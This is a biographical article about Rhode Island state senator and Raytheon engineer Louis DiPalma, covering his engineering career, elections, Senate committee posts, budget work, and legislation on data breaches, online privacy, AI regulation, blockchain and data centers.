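# Louis DiPalma: engineering career, Rhode Island Senate service and technology legislation

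## How did an engineer at Raytheon come to be elected to the Rhode Island Senate?

Louis DiPalma is an American engineer and Democratic politician who has represented District 12 in the Rhode Island Senate since January 2009. He has worked for Raytheon, the defense contractor, since 1983. According to his official General Assembly biography, *Senator Louis P. DiPalma*, he chairs the Senate's Finance Committee, which reviews the state budget. He is also secretary of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies (the AI Committee) and a member of the Education Committee. He served four years on the town council in Middletown, where he lives, before winning his Senate seat by 603 votes, unseating a Republican who had held office for 24 years.

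### The General Assembly and District 12

Rhode Island's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 75-seat House of Representatives and a 38-seat Senate. Senators serve two-year terms and can be re-elected without limit, and each represented an average of 28,899 residents after the 2020 census, according to Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island State Senate District 12*. Democrats dominate both chambers. On election night in November 2026, 30 of the first 32 Senate winners were Democrats, including DiPalma (Hense, 2026, *2026 Rhode Island General Election Results*).

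The Rhode Island legislature meets for about half the year, starting in early January. Ballotpedia's *Louis DiPalma* lists closing dates between mid-June and early July for every year from 2011 to 2024 except 2020, when the session ran to the end of August. Members usually keep other jobs, so a senator with a full career in industry is not unusual.

District 12, in the southeast corner of the state, covers Middletown and a small part of Newport, both on Aquidneck Island, and Tiverton and Little Compton across the Sakonnet River. Middletown had five of the district's ten polling places in the state's *2024 General Election* (2024) results, Tiverton had three, and Little Compton and Newport had one each. WhatsUpNewp (2026), a local news site, reported that DiPalma received 289 votes from the single Newport precinct in the September 2026 primary.

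### Four decades at Raytheon

DiPalma earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the University of Bridgeport, in Connecticut, in 1983. He joined Raytheon that year and, while working, earned a master's in computer science at Brown University, in Providence, in 1989. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects politicians' biographies, gives the fullest account of what he did next. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, gives a slightly different one.

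| Years | Vote Smart | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1996 | Engineer | Engineer |
| 1996–2000 | Southwest Engineering Sector Manager | Engineering Sector Manager |
| 1999–2000 | (no separate entry) | Systems Engineering Department Manager |
| 2000–2003 | Southwest Engineering Department Manager | Southwest Engineering Department Manager |
| 2003–2007 | Southwest Engineering Director | Southwest Engineering Director |
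| 2007–2010 | Technical Director | Technical Director |
| Since 2010 or 2011 | Chief Engineer-Undersea Systems (from 2011) | Engineering Director (from 2010) |

DiPalma spent thirteen years as an engineer and about eleven in management, then held senior technical posts. An engineering manager mostly hires engineers, assigns them to projects and keeps the work to budget and schedule. An engineering director does the same through other managers. A chief engineer is responsible for the design, which includes settling disagreements between teams over, for example, how a sonar should process its signals, and making sure the product works before the customer gets it. A technical director tends to be less involved in any single product and to advise on which technologies a business should pursue. Companies use these last two titles loosely, and the same person could plausibly hold either.

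Sources give different titles for DiPalma's current job. His official biography lists him as "Technical Director", while the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. DiPalma to chair Senate Finance Committee* (2023) uses "chief engineer". Vote Smart also lists him as chief engineer, with a reference to undersea work, and Ballotpedia uses "Engineering Director".

Ballotpedia's version is the easiest to discount. It cites Vote Smart, as consulted in June 2014, so it is probably a copy of an older Vote Smart entry rather than independent evidence. The official biography is harder to dismiss because its list of committee posts is up to date and includes the AI Committee, which has existed only since January 2025. But the rest of the text looks much older. It presents as current his seats on a Middletown school-buildings committee and a physics-teaching board, which began in 2006 and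 2005 according to Vote Smart. Vote Smart also lists him as technical director from 2007 to 2010, the period in which he became a senator and would have needed a biography. Most likely, "Technical Director" was correct when he entered the Senate and nobody changed it afterwards. If so, he has been a chief engineer since about 2011, and the dated 2023 release is the best support for this. Vote Smart's "present" should also be treated with some caution, because the same entry lists him as a "former" member of one commission with the dates "2010-present".

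The word "Southwest" in DiPalma's job title may be a mistake. "SW" is also the ordinary engineering abbreviation for software, and someone may have expanded "SW Engineering" wrongly when typing up his résumé. Read literally, the title would put him in charge of engineers in Arizona or Texas from 1996 or 2000 until 2007, yet he sat on the Middletown Town Council in Rhode Island for much of that time. His degrees are in computing, and the neighboring post in Ballotpedia's list, systems engineering, is named for a discipline, not a region. However, Raytheon does have large operations in Arizona, and no source settles the point. If the title should read "software," he spent seven to eleven years managing software engineers, which would be a more relevant background for a legislator on technology than the published titles suggest.

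None of these biographies names the site where he works, but "Undersea Systems" suggests it is Raytheon's campus in Portsmouth, just north of Middletown. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, has operated in Rhode Island for more than 60 years and employs more than 850 people there, according to company figures reported by WhatsUpNewp (2026). RTX's *Simulating the sea* (2025) describes Portsmouth as the company's center for undersea research and the origin of many of its sonars, torpedoes and mine detectors. Raytheon also tells job applicants that the site does radar work and has a test pad for classified radars and a fleet of six vessels.

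One example of the work at Portsmouth is Barracuda, an underwater vehicle that destroys drifting mines, though nothing connects DiPalma with it in particular. According to RTX, it photographs a suspected mine and sends the picture to a human operator, who confirms the target from a safe distance. The vehicle then uses four impellers to match the mine's drift, lines up and fires. Building such a vehicle takes computer engineering as well as mechanical engineering.

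DiPalma continued this career after entering politics. In a re-election interview, GoLocalProv's *Meet the Candidates Sen. Louis DiPalma*, he cited "34 years of engineering/business acumen" alongside his time in the Senate and said he was still working on problems of national defense. Counting from 1983, the interview dates to around 2017 or 2018. In December 2025, WhatsUpNewp (2025) still described him as a technical director at Raytheon. The wording matches the official biography almost exactly, so it adds little evidence about his title, but it is better evidence that he still had the job because DiPalma answered the site's questions for the same article.

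### From the town council to the Senate

DiPalma seems to have entered public life through his work with schools. According to Vote Smart, he sat on an industry committee of the East Bay Educational Collaborative from 1996 to 2001 that dealt with science kits for elementary classrooms. In 2000 he joined an advisory committee for the computing and electrical engineering departments at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. He joined the physics-teaching board and an advisory committee of the Rhode Island Space Grant Consortium in 2005, and a state advisory committee on science and mathematics education in 2007. School systems want engineers from large local employers on such boards, and serving on them would have brought him into contact with local officials well before he ran for the Senate.

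By then DiPalma held local office himself, on the Middletown Town Council, where he served from 2004 to 2008. He described this as two terms in an interview for GoLocalProv's *RI PowerPlayer*. His assignments had little to do with technology. Vote Smart lists him as the council's liaison to a committee on open space and playing fields and to another on Kempenaar Valley, and as a member of a regional recycling committee. From 2006 he also belonged to a commission on consolidating the schools of Aquidneck Island, whose three municipalities, Newport, Middletown and Portsmouth, run separate systems. Consolidation had long been debated on the island, and it concerned money as much as teaching. It gave him early experience with both subjects, which he would later handle in the Senate.

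DiPalma ran for the Senate in 2008. He was unopposed in the Democratic primary that September and received all 365 votes, according to the state's *2008 Statewide Primary* (2008) results. In the general election he faced the incumbent, June Gibbs.

Gibbs, a Republican, was 86 on election day. She had won election to the Senate in 1984 and had been its deputy minority leader since 1985. She knew Middletown at least as well as DiPalma did. Her obituary, Memorial Funeral Home's *June Nesbitt Gibbs* (2012), records eight years on the same town council, where she was the first woman to serve and the first to be its president. She had also sat on the Senate Finance Committee, which DiPalma now chairs. Like DiPalma, she had technical training, with a master's degree in mathematics from Boston University. As a Navy lieutenant in the Second World War, she had worked on breaking the German submarine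 code.

June Gibbs first represented a district made up of Middletown and Portsmouth, according to the Rhode Island Senate resolution *Extending Condolences on the Passing of the Honorable June Gibbs* (2012). After redistricting, she won re-election in the new District 12, which added parts of Newport, Tiverton and Little Compton. DiPalma was one of the five senators who introduced the resolution.

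DiPalma narrowly unseated Gibbs. The Rhode Island Board of Elections' *2008 General Election* (2008) gives him 6,558 votes (52.4 percent) and her 5,955 (47.6 percent). Both had been councilors in Middletown, which had eight of the district's fourteen precincts. They also raised similar amounts, $12,210 for DiPalma and $12,507 for Gibbs according to Ballotpedia, so money does not explain the outcome. Barack Obama, at the top of the Democratic ticket, carried Rhode Island easily that day, which probably helped DiPalma, though how much is guesswork.

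Technology was probably not an issue in the race, although the surviving record of the campaign is thin. The best evidence is the later GoLocalProv interview, in which DiPalma listed his 2008 promises. They were fiscal responsibility (by which he meant a lasting repair of the state's budget deficits), fairer funding for education, economic development that included "green" industry, and more cooperation between towns. None of them concerned computing, data or cybersecurity. His account is bound to be selective, since he gave it about a decade later, in the middle of another campaign. But he championed computer science in schools in the same interview, so he would have had every reason to mention a technology pledge if he had made one.

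In FairVote's 2008 *Rhode Island General Assembly Candidate Survey Results*, DiPalma supported electing the president by national popular vote and letting 16- and 17-year-olds register in advance. FairVote campaigns for electoral reform and chose the questions, so his answers don't show what his own priorities were. *Middletown Candidates' Forum* (2008), a local blog post, covers that autumn's town council race rather than the Senate contest, but it shows what concerned voters in the district's largest town two months before the election. The audience asked about affordable housing, recruiting minority teachers and merging school systems, the last of which was close to DiPalma's promise of regional cooperation.

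His profession shows in one of his promises, which offered a "new perspective and workable solutions to complex problems", though this described a way of working rather than a technology policy. He took office on January 6, 2009, and kept his job at Raytheon.

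## What posts has he held in the Senate, and how did he rise?

DiPalma has sat on the Education and Finance committees since he took his seat in 2009. He rose mostly through Finance, where he spent four years as an ordinary member and ten as a vice chair before becoming chair in January 2023. The table below follows Ballotpedia up to 2022 and draws on Vote Smart and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Senate Leaders* (2025) for later years.

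| Session | Finance | Education | Other committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Member | Member | – |
| 2011–12 | Member | Member | Government Oversight (member) |
| 2013–14 | First vice chair | Secretary | – |
| 2015–16 | First vice chair | Member | – |
| 2017–18 | Vice chair | Member | Health Care Oversight (member) |
| 2019–20 | First vice chair | Member | – |
| 2021–22 | First vice chair | Member | Rules, Government Ethics and Oversight (chair) |
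| 2023–24 | Chair | Member | – |
| 2025–26 | Chair | Member | AI Committee (secretary) |

### Who hands out the posts

Under the Rhode Island Senate's *Adopting the Rules of the Senate for Years 2025-2026* (2025), the Senate President appoints the members of every committee and picks its chair, vice chair and secretary from among them. Earlier rules may have differed in detail. The committee rules don't reserve a chair for the longest-serving member, so a senator who wants one needs the president's confidence.

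DiPalma's first seat on Finance is probably weak evidence that Senate leaders favored him. Under the current rules, every senator outside the top leadership must sit on Finance, Judiciary, Commerce, or Health and Human Services, so a newcomer has a fair chance of being assigned to Finance. His promotion in 2013 is better evidence. M. Teresa Paiva Weed was Senate president then, and in a 2015 interview with GoLocalProv he credited her with his Finance assignment. Dominick Ruggerio, who became president in March 2017, kept him as vice chair and later made him chair of two committees.

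The lesser offices carry little formal power. A vice chair runs the meeting and sets the agenda when the chair is away. The committee rules attach no duties to the post of secretary, DiPalma's position on the AI Committee. He would have learned the budget in detail during ten years as deputy on Finance. He seems to have concentrated on health and human services, the largest share of state spending, and told GoLocalProv that he had kept "a keen focus" on it.

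Chris Semonelli, a supporter from Middletown, wrote in a 2021 letter to WhatsUpNewp that DiPalma had chaired the Finance subcommittee on health and human services for 13 years. That can't be quite right, since DiPalma had been in the Senate for only about 12 years at the time. A shorter time as chair would fit his own account.

### Study commissions and Medicaid

Much of DiPalma's early leadership experience came from study commissions, temporary panels the legislature sets up to examine a subject and report on it. They can recommend laws but not pass them. By 2015 he was co-chairing a joint commission on towns sharing services and another on planning for the state's defense economy, and he chaired a Senate commission on the Division of Motor Vehicles. He held the defense economy post while working for Raytheon.

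He had also co-chaired a Senate task force on the state's child-welfare department and a commission on paying for transportation. According to Vote Smart, he also served as secretary of a commission on municipal pensions and sat on others on liquefied natural gas and vocational education funding. His work on shared services followed from his 2008 promise of more cooperation between towns.

The clearest link between DiPalma's commission work and a result is in transportation. Besides co-chairing the funding study, he served on a commission on how to pay for the bridges of the East Bay, the part of the state east of Narragansett Bay. In a list of accomplishments he gave GoLocalProv, he included legislation that removed the tolls on the Sakonnet River Bridge and set up a broader source of money for road and bridge repair. The bridge joins the two halves of his district, so people paid the toll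 to drive between them. He shared the credit with "many, many partners", and it is unclear how much of the outcome was his doing.

In 2015 Governor Gina Raimondo appointed DiPalma to a working group on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes or disabilities. The group had to find about $200 million in savings. Because the federal government paid roughly half of Rhode Island's Medicaid bill, he expected the state to save a little over $90 million.

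He said that about 16,000 people, 7 percent of those enrolled, accounted for 66 percent of the spending, or some $1.1 billion, which explains where the group would look. Spending was roughly $68,000 a person for them and about $2,600 for everyone else. DiPalma was assigned long-term care and the system for funding services to people with developmental disabilities. Both are expensive per person, so he was probably working on the costliest part of the program. He argued that policy should come first and the budget second, which is harder to do with a savings target and an April deadline.

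### Elections and a bid for lieutenant governor

DiPalma could build up this experience because he was rarely in danger of losing his seat. Republicans have opposed him in only three of his nine re-election campaigns. Ballotpedia gives these results:

| Year | DiPalma | Republican opponent | DiPalma's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,911 | Amy Veri, 5,059 | 61.0% |
| 2018 | 7,296 | Amy Veri, 3,714 | 66.2% |
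| 2022 | 7,614 | Stephen Horridge, 3,722 | 67.1% |

His share of the vote rose each time, although he received fewer votes in 2018 and 2022 than in 2016, a presidential year with higher turnout. The Republican vote fell by more than a quarter. He had no opponent on the ballot in 2010, 2012, 2014, 2020 or 2024, and has never faced another Democrat in a primary for the seat.

Hense (2026) reported in *Every Incumbent in the Rhode Island Senate Secures Re-Nomination* that no Republican had qualified for the District 12 primary. DiPalma won the general election on November 3, 2026. Hense's election-night list gives no vote total for him.

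DiPalma once tried to leave the Senate for higher office by appointment. In early 2021, Governor Raimondo was about to become President Biden's commerce secretary. Her lieutenant governor, Dan McKee, would succeed her and could then choose his replacement. WhatsUpNewp reported at the time that DiPalma hoped to be chosen.

About 80 people applied to be lieutenant governor, according to the Associated Press (2021). McKee cut the list to ten and then, on March 24, to five, with DiPalma still on it. The position paid nearly $123,000 a year and had few official duties. McKee nominated Sabina Matos, the president of the Providence City Council, according to the state's announcement, *Governor McKee Announces Sabina Matos as his Lieutenant Governor Nominee*. Asked in December 2025 whether he would seek higher office, DiPalma told WhatsUpNewp, "No, not at this time."

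### From Oversight to Finance

DiPalma was already chairing a committee when McKee passed him over. In the 2021–22 session he led Rules, Government Ethics and Oversight (the Oversight Committee), which handles the Senate's rules and ethical standards and monitors the rest of state government. It reviews the auditor general's reports, examines how well public agencies perform, and can consider whether to reorganize or close them. The committee mainly makes recommendations, so its chair relies on hearings and publicity to get agencies to change.

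A Senate committee chair calls the meetings, sets the agenda, decides whether members of the public may testify and can require a witness to speak under oath. The chair can also transfer a bill to another committee if it seems to belong there.

If a bill's sponsor makes a timely written request, the chair must schedule a hearing, and the committee must then consider the bill within a set number of days. But the Rhode Island Senate counts holding a bill for further study, which means setting it aside without a vote on its merits, as consideration. A committee can therefore meet every deadline without advancing the bill.

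Ruggerio moved DiPalma to the chair of Finance on January 10, 2023. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's announcement, Ruggerio praised DiPalma's "tireless work ethic", his leadership of the Oversight Committee and his record on Finance, and said that a recession might be coming. DiPalma's ten years as a vice chair of Finance are a more substantial and verifiable reason for the choice than the general praise, which is typical of a press release. Ruggerio mentioned no particular Oversight inquiry, so it is hard to tell which part of that work impressed him.

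The new post was a clear promotion. Finance handles all legislation on revenue, spending and taxes, and inquires into the state's debt. Its chair can create as many subcommittees as seem necessary. Many bills mainly about other subjects also need money, so the committee has a say well beyond tax policy. DiPalma called approving the budget the "single most important task facing the General Assembly each year".

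### How the fiscal 2027 budget passed

The budget for the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2026 shows how the job works. McKee proposed a plan in January, legislators revised it over the following months, and the House passed the $15.2 billion bill 65 to 10 on Friday, June 5. The Senate Finance Committee was due to consider it on Monday, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *House approves 2027 state budget bill* (2026). The full Senate passed it 32 to 6 on Tuesday.

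The Senate had only four days to examine the largest budget in the state's history, so the real bargaining had to come earlier. Marvin Abney, who chaired the House Finance Committee, described the bill as a collaboration between the House, the Senate and the governor's office in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *General Assembly approves 2027 state budget bill* (2026). DiPalma also spoke of a partnership among the three. Both finance chairs represented Middletown, which is striking for a town of its size. By the time the bill reached DiPalma's committee, his main task was to get the agreed text through intact.

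In that text, legislators spread McKee's proposed three-percentage-point increase in the tax on income above $1 million over three years instead of one. They put $115 million of higher Medicaid payments to healthcare providers into a single year instead of the two he had planned. They also added $15 million for hospitals' unpaid care and more than $24 million for schools, and refused McKee a line-item veto, which would have let governors strike out individual parts of a budget.

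The health spending fits DiPalma's long-standing interest, but it is impossible to say how much of it he secured. Lawson, by then Senate President, also named healthcare access as a Senate priority for the year.

On the Senate floor, DiPalma's side defeated a dozen amendments. The closest vote concerned road paving, according to News From The States' *FY27 budget heads to Gov. McKee's desk after Senate approval* (2026). When a utility digs up a street, it may have to repave the whole width. State regulators had effectively stopped Rhode Island Energy from profiting on that work, and the budget reversed that protection. Dawn Euer, a Democrat from Newport, proposed an amendment to spare customers the cost. Progressives and Republicans joined to support it, but it failed 16 to 22.

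DiPalma asked senators to wait until January, when they would have more time to deal with the paving provision. He didn't defend it on its merits, at least in that account. A Finance chair had a practical reason to ask for the delay. Both chambers must pass a bill in the same form, so even one successful amendment would have sent the whole budget back to the House two days before the session was due to end. This left senators little room to fix a provision that 16 of them opposed.

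Jessica de la Cruz, the Republican leader, also complained about the speed, saying she wanted "more than a few hours between the committee vote and the floor vote". The published schedule left closer to a day, but her complaint is largely valid. The Senate's rules require 24 hours' notice before a committee considers a rewritten bill, but exempt the annual budget. A spokesman for Lawson replied that the leadership had chosen Tuesday to leave room for debate.

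McKee signed the budget soon after it passed. The previous year he had let the budget become law without his signature.

### Ruggerio's death and the chair under Lawson

The leadership that gave DiPalma the Finance chair had changed by then. Ruggerio had kept DiPalma in the post in January 2025, when he appointed new chairs for six other committees. Ruggerio died on April 21, and eight days later the Senate elected Valarie Lawson, the majority leader, to succeed him. She received 24 votes, against eight for Ryan Pearson, a former majority leader, and four for de la Cruz. DiPalma had supported Lawson in the Democratic caucus beforehand, according to Ocean State Media's *Lawson Wins R.I. Senate Presidency While Retaining Prominent Union Role*.

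DiPalma stayed on as Finance chair. Replacing an experienced chair would have been an odd choice with about six weeks of the session left and a budget still to pass. Lawson did have to replace one committee chair within days, Frank Ciccone of Labor and Gaming, but only because he had become majority leader. She promoted the committee's vice chair, John Burke, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Senator John Burke appointed chairman of the Senate Committee on Labor* (2025). In June DiPalma presented the fiscal 2026 budget as chair, calling it "not a flashy budget".

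His current appointment runs until January 5, 2027. On November 5, 2026, two days after the election, Senate Democrats endorsed Lawson for another term as president and re-elected Ciccone as majority leader. The Rhode Island General Assembly's release names no committee chairs for 2027–28. The full Senate elects its president on the first day of the January session. Ruggerio announced his committee chairs within about a week of that day in both 2023 and 2025. If Lawson follows the same timetable, DiPalma should know by mid-January whether he will handle a fifth budget as chair.

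## How did cybersecurity, technology and AI become part of his legislative work?

DiPalma's work on technology law began with legislation on stolen personal data. He sponsored Rhode Island's main data breach statute in 2015, tried to tighten it in 2022 and 2023, and took up online privacy and AI in 2024. He has had more success with data bills than with AI bills, since neither of his two general AI bills got out of committee.

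### Data breaches

The Identity Theft Protection Act of 2015 replaced a 2005 state law and governs how organizations must respond to breaches of the personal information they keep. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Identity Theft Protection* (2015) lists DiPalma first among the five Senate sponsors. The act gave organizations 45 days to notify victims, extended protection to health data and paper records, and required organizations to notify the attorney general of larger breaches. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra ranked the 45-day deadline among the shortest in any state. Governor Raimondo signed the act that June. At a ceremonial signing in August, DiPalma said that personal information "floats around in cyberspace, often with completely inadequate protections", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *'Identity Theft Protection' legislation signed into law* (2015).

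Seven years later, he thought the 45-day limit was too long. His bill, 2022-S 2664, would have cut it to 15 days and given victims at least five years of identity theft protection services. In a State House release, *Sen. DiPalma's bill that protects employees after data breaches* (2022), he cited a recent breach at the Rhode Island Public Transit Authority. The Senate passed the bill, but it never became law. The history under the current statute, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Notification of breach*, lists acts from 2015 and 2023 but none from 2022.

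DiPalma tried again with 2023-S 0425, which added a duty to tell the state police about a cybersecurity incident within 24 hours. Organized labor backed him. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Senate approves Chairman DiPalma's bill that protects employees after data breaches* (2023), Pat Crowley of the Rhode Island AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, said a 2021 breach had affected thousands of union members and their families. Crowley did not name the breached agency, which was probably the transit authority. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, 2023. It then stopped in a House committee, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 425*.

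Representative Terri Cortvriend's matching House bill did pass. It took effect on June 27, 2023 without the governor's signature, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5684*. The current 24-hour duty comes from her bill, since the history in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Notification of cybersecurity incident* (2023) cites a 2023 act with the same effective date. So neither amendment became law under DiPalma's bill number, but much of the 2023 one did under Cortvriend's. The two had also sponsored matching bills in 2022, and it is fair to credit them both.

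Legislators softened the plan before enacting it. The final text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Identity Theft Protection Act of 2015* (2023), gives state and municipal agencies 30 days to notify victims instead of 15, and keeps the limit for private companies at 45. It also keeps the five years of protection services for victims of agency breaches. The enacted 24-hour rule applies only to agencies, while DiPalma's version would have covered private organizations too.

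Even so, the police notice covers incidents that the older rule did not. An agency has 24 hours to notify police after it detects unauthorized access that could endanger critical systems, such as water, energy or emergency networks, even if no personal data is missing. It reports only what it knows so far. Under the older rule, the agency has 30 days to notify victims, starting once it has confirmed a breach and can work out what to tell them.

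Senator Victoria Gu, a Democrat from Westerly, has since led efforts to update the 2015 act. DiPalma cosponsored her 2026 rewrite, S 2638, which proposed new definitions and higher penalties. The Senate passed it, and the last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* is its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on June 4.

### Online privacy and a first attempt at AI

The broadest technology law for which DiPalma was lead Senate sponsor is the Rhode Island Data Transparency and Privacy Protection Act, 2024-S 2500. Commercial websites that collect and sell personal data must disclose what they collect and which kinds of data they share. Businesses have further duties if they handle the data of at least 35,000 customers, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of $100 to $500 for each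 intentional disclosure that violates it.

McKee let the act become law without his signature in June 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Rhode Island was the nineteenth state to pass a comprehensive privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comprehensive Privacy Anchors in the Ocean State*.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *General Assembly passes Shanley, DiPalma legislation to provide data transparency* (2024) summarizes the act as giving customers of the larger businesses a right to opt out of data collection, which goes ahead unless they object. DiPalma, who compared the internet to the "Wild West," instead said the act would let people "opt in." The House sponsor, Evan Shanley, had already led a special commission on internet privacy, and the idea was at least as much his as DiPalma's.

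Shanley also took part in the General Assembly's early work on AI. In June 2023 the House adopted a resolution asking the state's administration department and technology office to review their use of AI and automated decision systems. DiPalma did not sponsor it. The Rhode Island House of Representatives' *Respectfully Requesting the Department of Administration and the Office of Information Technology* (2023) lists ten sponsors, all House members, including Shanley.

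DiPalma introduced 2024-S 2888, a bill on AI built to decide who gets a job, a home, credit, schooling, healthcare or insurance, on March 22, 2024. The bill, *Automated Decision Tools* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2024), would have required a company to assess such a system's effects before using it and every year afterward, including the risk that it would reject people of a particular race or sex more often than others. The system's developer would have had to supply the information needed for that assessment and evaluate its own design for unlawful bias.

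The bill's weak point was enforcement. Companies would have publicly certified their own compliance while their assessments stayed confidential, and the attorney general could have obtained an assessment only by subpoena during an investigation. Rejected applicants would have had no way to read the assessments. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee. Its cosponsors included Gu and Valarie Lawson, who became Senate President a year later.

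### The AI Committee and the high-risk AI bill

The Rhode Island Senate's *Amending the Rules of the Senate for the Years 2023-2024* (2025) created a committee on January 14, 2025, to handle all legislation on the creation, use and regulation of AI and emerging technologies. Ten senators introduced the resolution, including Gu but not DiPalma.

Ruggerio made Gu chair and DiPalma secretary. Gu has a computer science degree from Harvard and has worked as a software engineer. The vice chair, John Burke, had spent about 40 years as a programmer and database designer. Castro (2025), in *Charlestown's state Senator Victoria Gu to head new committee on artificial intelligence*, also listed DiPalma among the members with technical experience and said his job was at Raytheon's Portsmouth site. DiPalma already chaired the Finance Committee, which may be why Ruggerio chose Gu, who was first elected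 in 2022, as chair.

Gu expected the committee to first take up the December 2024 breach of RIBridges, the state's public benefits system, in which hackers took the personal data of about 657,000 people. The new committee therefore covered data security, DiPalma's older subject, as well as AI.

DiPalma introduced a much longer AI bill in March 2025. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or 2025-S 0627, was 25 pages long, compared with five for the 2024 bill. It applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people. From October 2026, developers of these systems would have had to use reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. They would also have had to tell businesses using a system what data it was trained on, how it had been tested and where it was likely to fail.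 Those businesses would then have assessed the system's impact. Companies that build someone else's AI into their own products would have had separate duties.

Under the definition, an AI output did not count as a substantial factor if a person took part in the processing, meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. A lender might therefore have avoided the law by having a loan officer check every application.

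The ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group, supported the bill's goal but objected in its *Testimony on 25-S 627* (2025) that victims of discrimination could not sue and that companies could earn a legal presumption of reasonable care mostly by filing the right documents. It also wanted a program to test AI systems before release, and it criticized a rule that would have developers report discrimination to the attorney general only after it had affected at least 1,000 people.

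DiPalma answered the last point at the hearing by comparing the threshold with the state's data breach law, which he had sponsored in 2015. That law requires an organization to notify the attorney general only if a breach affects more than 500 residents. The ACLU of Rhode Island replied that the law still requires notice to every victim, however few. It added that a developer may never learn how many people its system has treated unfairly, whereas an organization can count exposed records.

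The ACLU made the stronger argument, though it overstated the burden of proof. Under the bill, a developer whose tests showed that a system was "reasonably likely" to have harmed 1,000 people would have had to report it, so a statistical estimate might have been enough. But a developer that ran no such tests and heard nothing from its customers would have had nothing to report.

The committee heard the bill and held it for further study on May 12, 2025. It had postponed two earlier hearings, one at DiPalma's request and the other on April 21, the day Ruggerio died. FastDemocracy's *SB 627* lists no further action.

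Opposition on the committee is an unlikely explanation, since five of the seven senators Ruggerio had appointed to it in January sponsored the bill. A committee can also approve a bill after holding it, as the Labor Committee did with DiPalma's breach bill, which it held on May 17, 2023, and approved eight days later. This bill was long and contested, and its first hearing was in mid-May, so a lack of time may be enough to explain the outcome.

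### The 2026 session

In December 2025 DiPalma told WhatsUpNewp that he planned to "build upon" his earlier AI legislation. He almost certainly did not reintroduce the high-risk AI bill in 2026. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI, crypto*, counted at least nine AI proposals that year and described nine, none of them a general law on high-risk systems. The closest was an 11-page bill on surveillance and automated decisions at work, which passed the Senate but not the House. The tracking site LegiList also shows no high-risk AI act among DiPalma's 2026 bills, but its list is incomplete, since it omits his blockchain resolution.

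DiPalma instead cosponsored narrower bills. Two of them, with Senator Lori Urso as lead sponsor, became law. One requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The other essentially bars AI from practicing therapy. A third bill, on health insurers' use of AI, passed the Senate but failed in the House. The General Assembly was evidently more willing to regulate one use of AI at a time than to pass a general law.

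The measure DiPalma led to success in 2026 created a commission to study blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, and the cryptocurrencies that run on it. It had taken several years:

| Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | S 2502 | A Senate committee held it for further study |
| 2025 | S 373 | Passed the Senate 36 to 0, then stalled in the House |
| 2026 | S 2198 | The Senate adopted it on June 10 |

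The Rhode Island Senate's *Creating a Special Legislative Commission to Study Blockchain and Cryptocurrency* (2026) probably succeeded where earlier versions had failed because it was a Senate resolution, which didn't need House approval. The 2024 version and the House's 2025 version were joint resolutions, which both chambers must pass, and a House committee held the 2025 version for further study. The House has no seats on the ten-member commission, which DiPalma was still making calls to fill in mid-July. An interim report is due on January 5, 2027, and a final one a year later.

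The commission has a more commercial purpose than his AI bills. Its job is to recommend laws that would make Rhode Island the most "pro business state" for blockchain, along with "appropriate consumer protections".

One of DiPalma's two data center bills, S 2346, would have offered property, sales and use tax exemptions to data centers that located in the state. The other, S 2776, would have made data centers needing 50 megawatts or more pay for all the power plants and lines built to serve them, kept those costs off other customers' bills, and required yearly reports on water use. The Senate Commerce Committee heard both bills on March 10, 2026, and held them for further study.

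DiPalma sponsored a version of the tax break in 2025, but legislators shelved it after the state's tax administrator warned that it lacked clear requirements to create jobs and might reward out-of-state firms for little local benefit. He filed it again in January 2026. The safeguards followed in March and closely resembled a House bill by Representative Brian Kennedy.

DiPalma openly linked data center regulation to his tax break. Before he filed his own safeguards, he called Kennedy's bill and the tax break a "companion set" and thought the regulation would help the tax break pass (Voghel, 2026, *Legislation would regulate data centers in R.I.*). By July he was stressing the harm done in states such as Virginia, which had invited data centers early without such rules. He may well have believed in the safeguards for their own sake, but they were also part of a plan to attract the industry.

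Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Castro that Rhode Island "always seems to be late to the game" on technology and that its bills seemed to have little impact. He cited the blockchain commission, which was set up after the technology had been through most of its cycle of hype and disappointment. Wyoming created a similar commission in 2018.

The criticism applies more to blockchain than to the rest of DiPalma's record. The 2015 deadline for reporting data breaches was one of the shortest in the country, and Rhode Island was near the middle of the states on privacy. DiPalma had a general AI bill ready in early 2024, and the delay since then has been in passing one.

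DiPalma doesn't expect legislators to keep up with technology. "If we think we're going to keep pace, we're going to fail," he told Castro. He sees their job as putting safeguards in place so that people aren't harmed. That is a sensible standard, but the two main AI bills he wrote to meet it didn't pass. The breach laws mostly help victims limit the damage after a breach.

### His reasons for working on technology

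DiPalma gave his fullest explanation in the December 2025 statement to WhatsUpNewp, in which he named AI as one of his priorities for the coming session. He cited his master's degree in computer science, his post on the AI Committee and his membership of a National Conference of State Legislatures task force on AI, cybersecurity and data privacy. He wanted AI to work "for the betterment of society and not the converse".

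In the statement, DiPalma focused more on why voters should trust him on AI than on how he came to work on it. He didn't mention Raytheon or any event that drew him to the subject. He introduced S 2888 ten months before the AI Committee existed, so his work on AI didn't begin there. His record on such bills may have helped him get his seat on the committee, though Ruggerio didn't give that as a reason.

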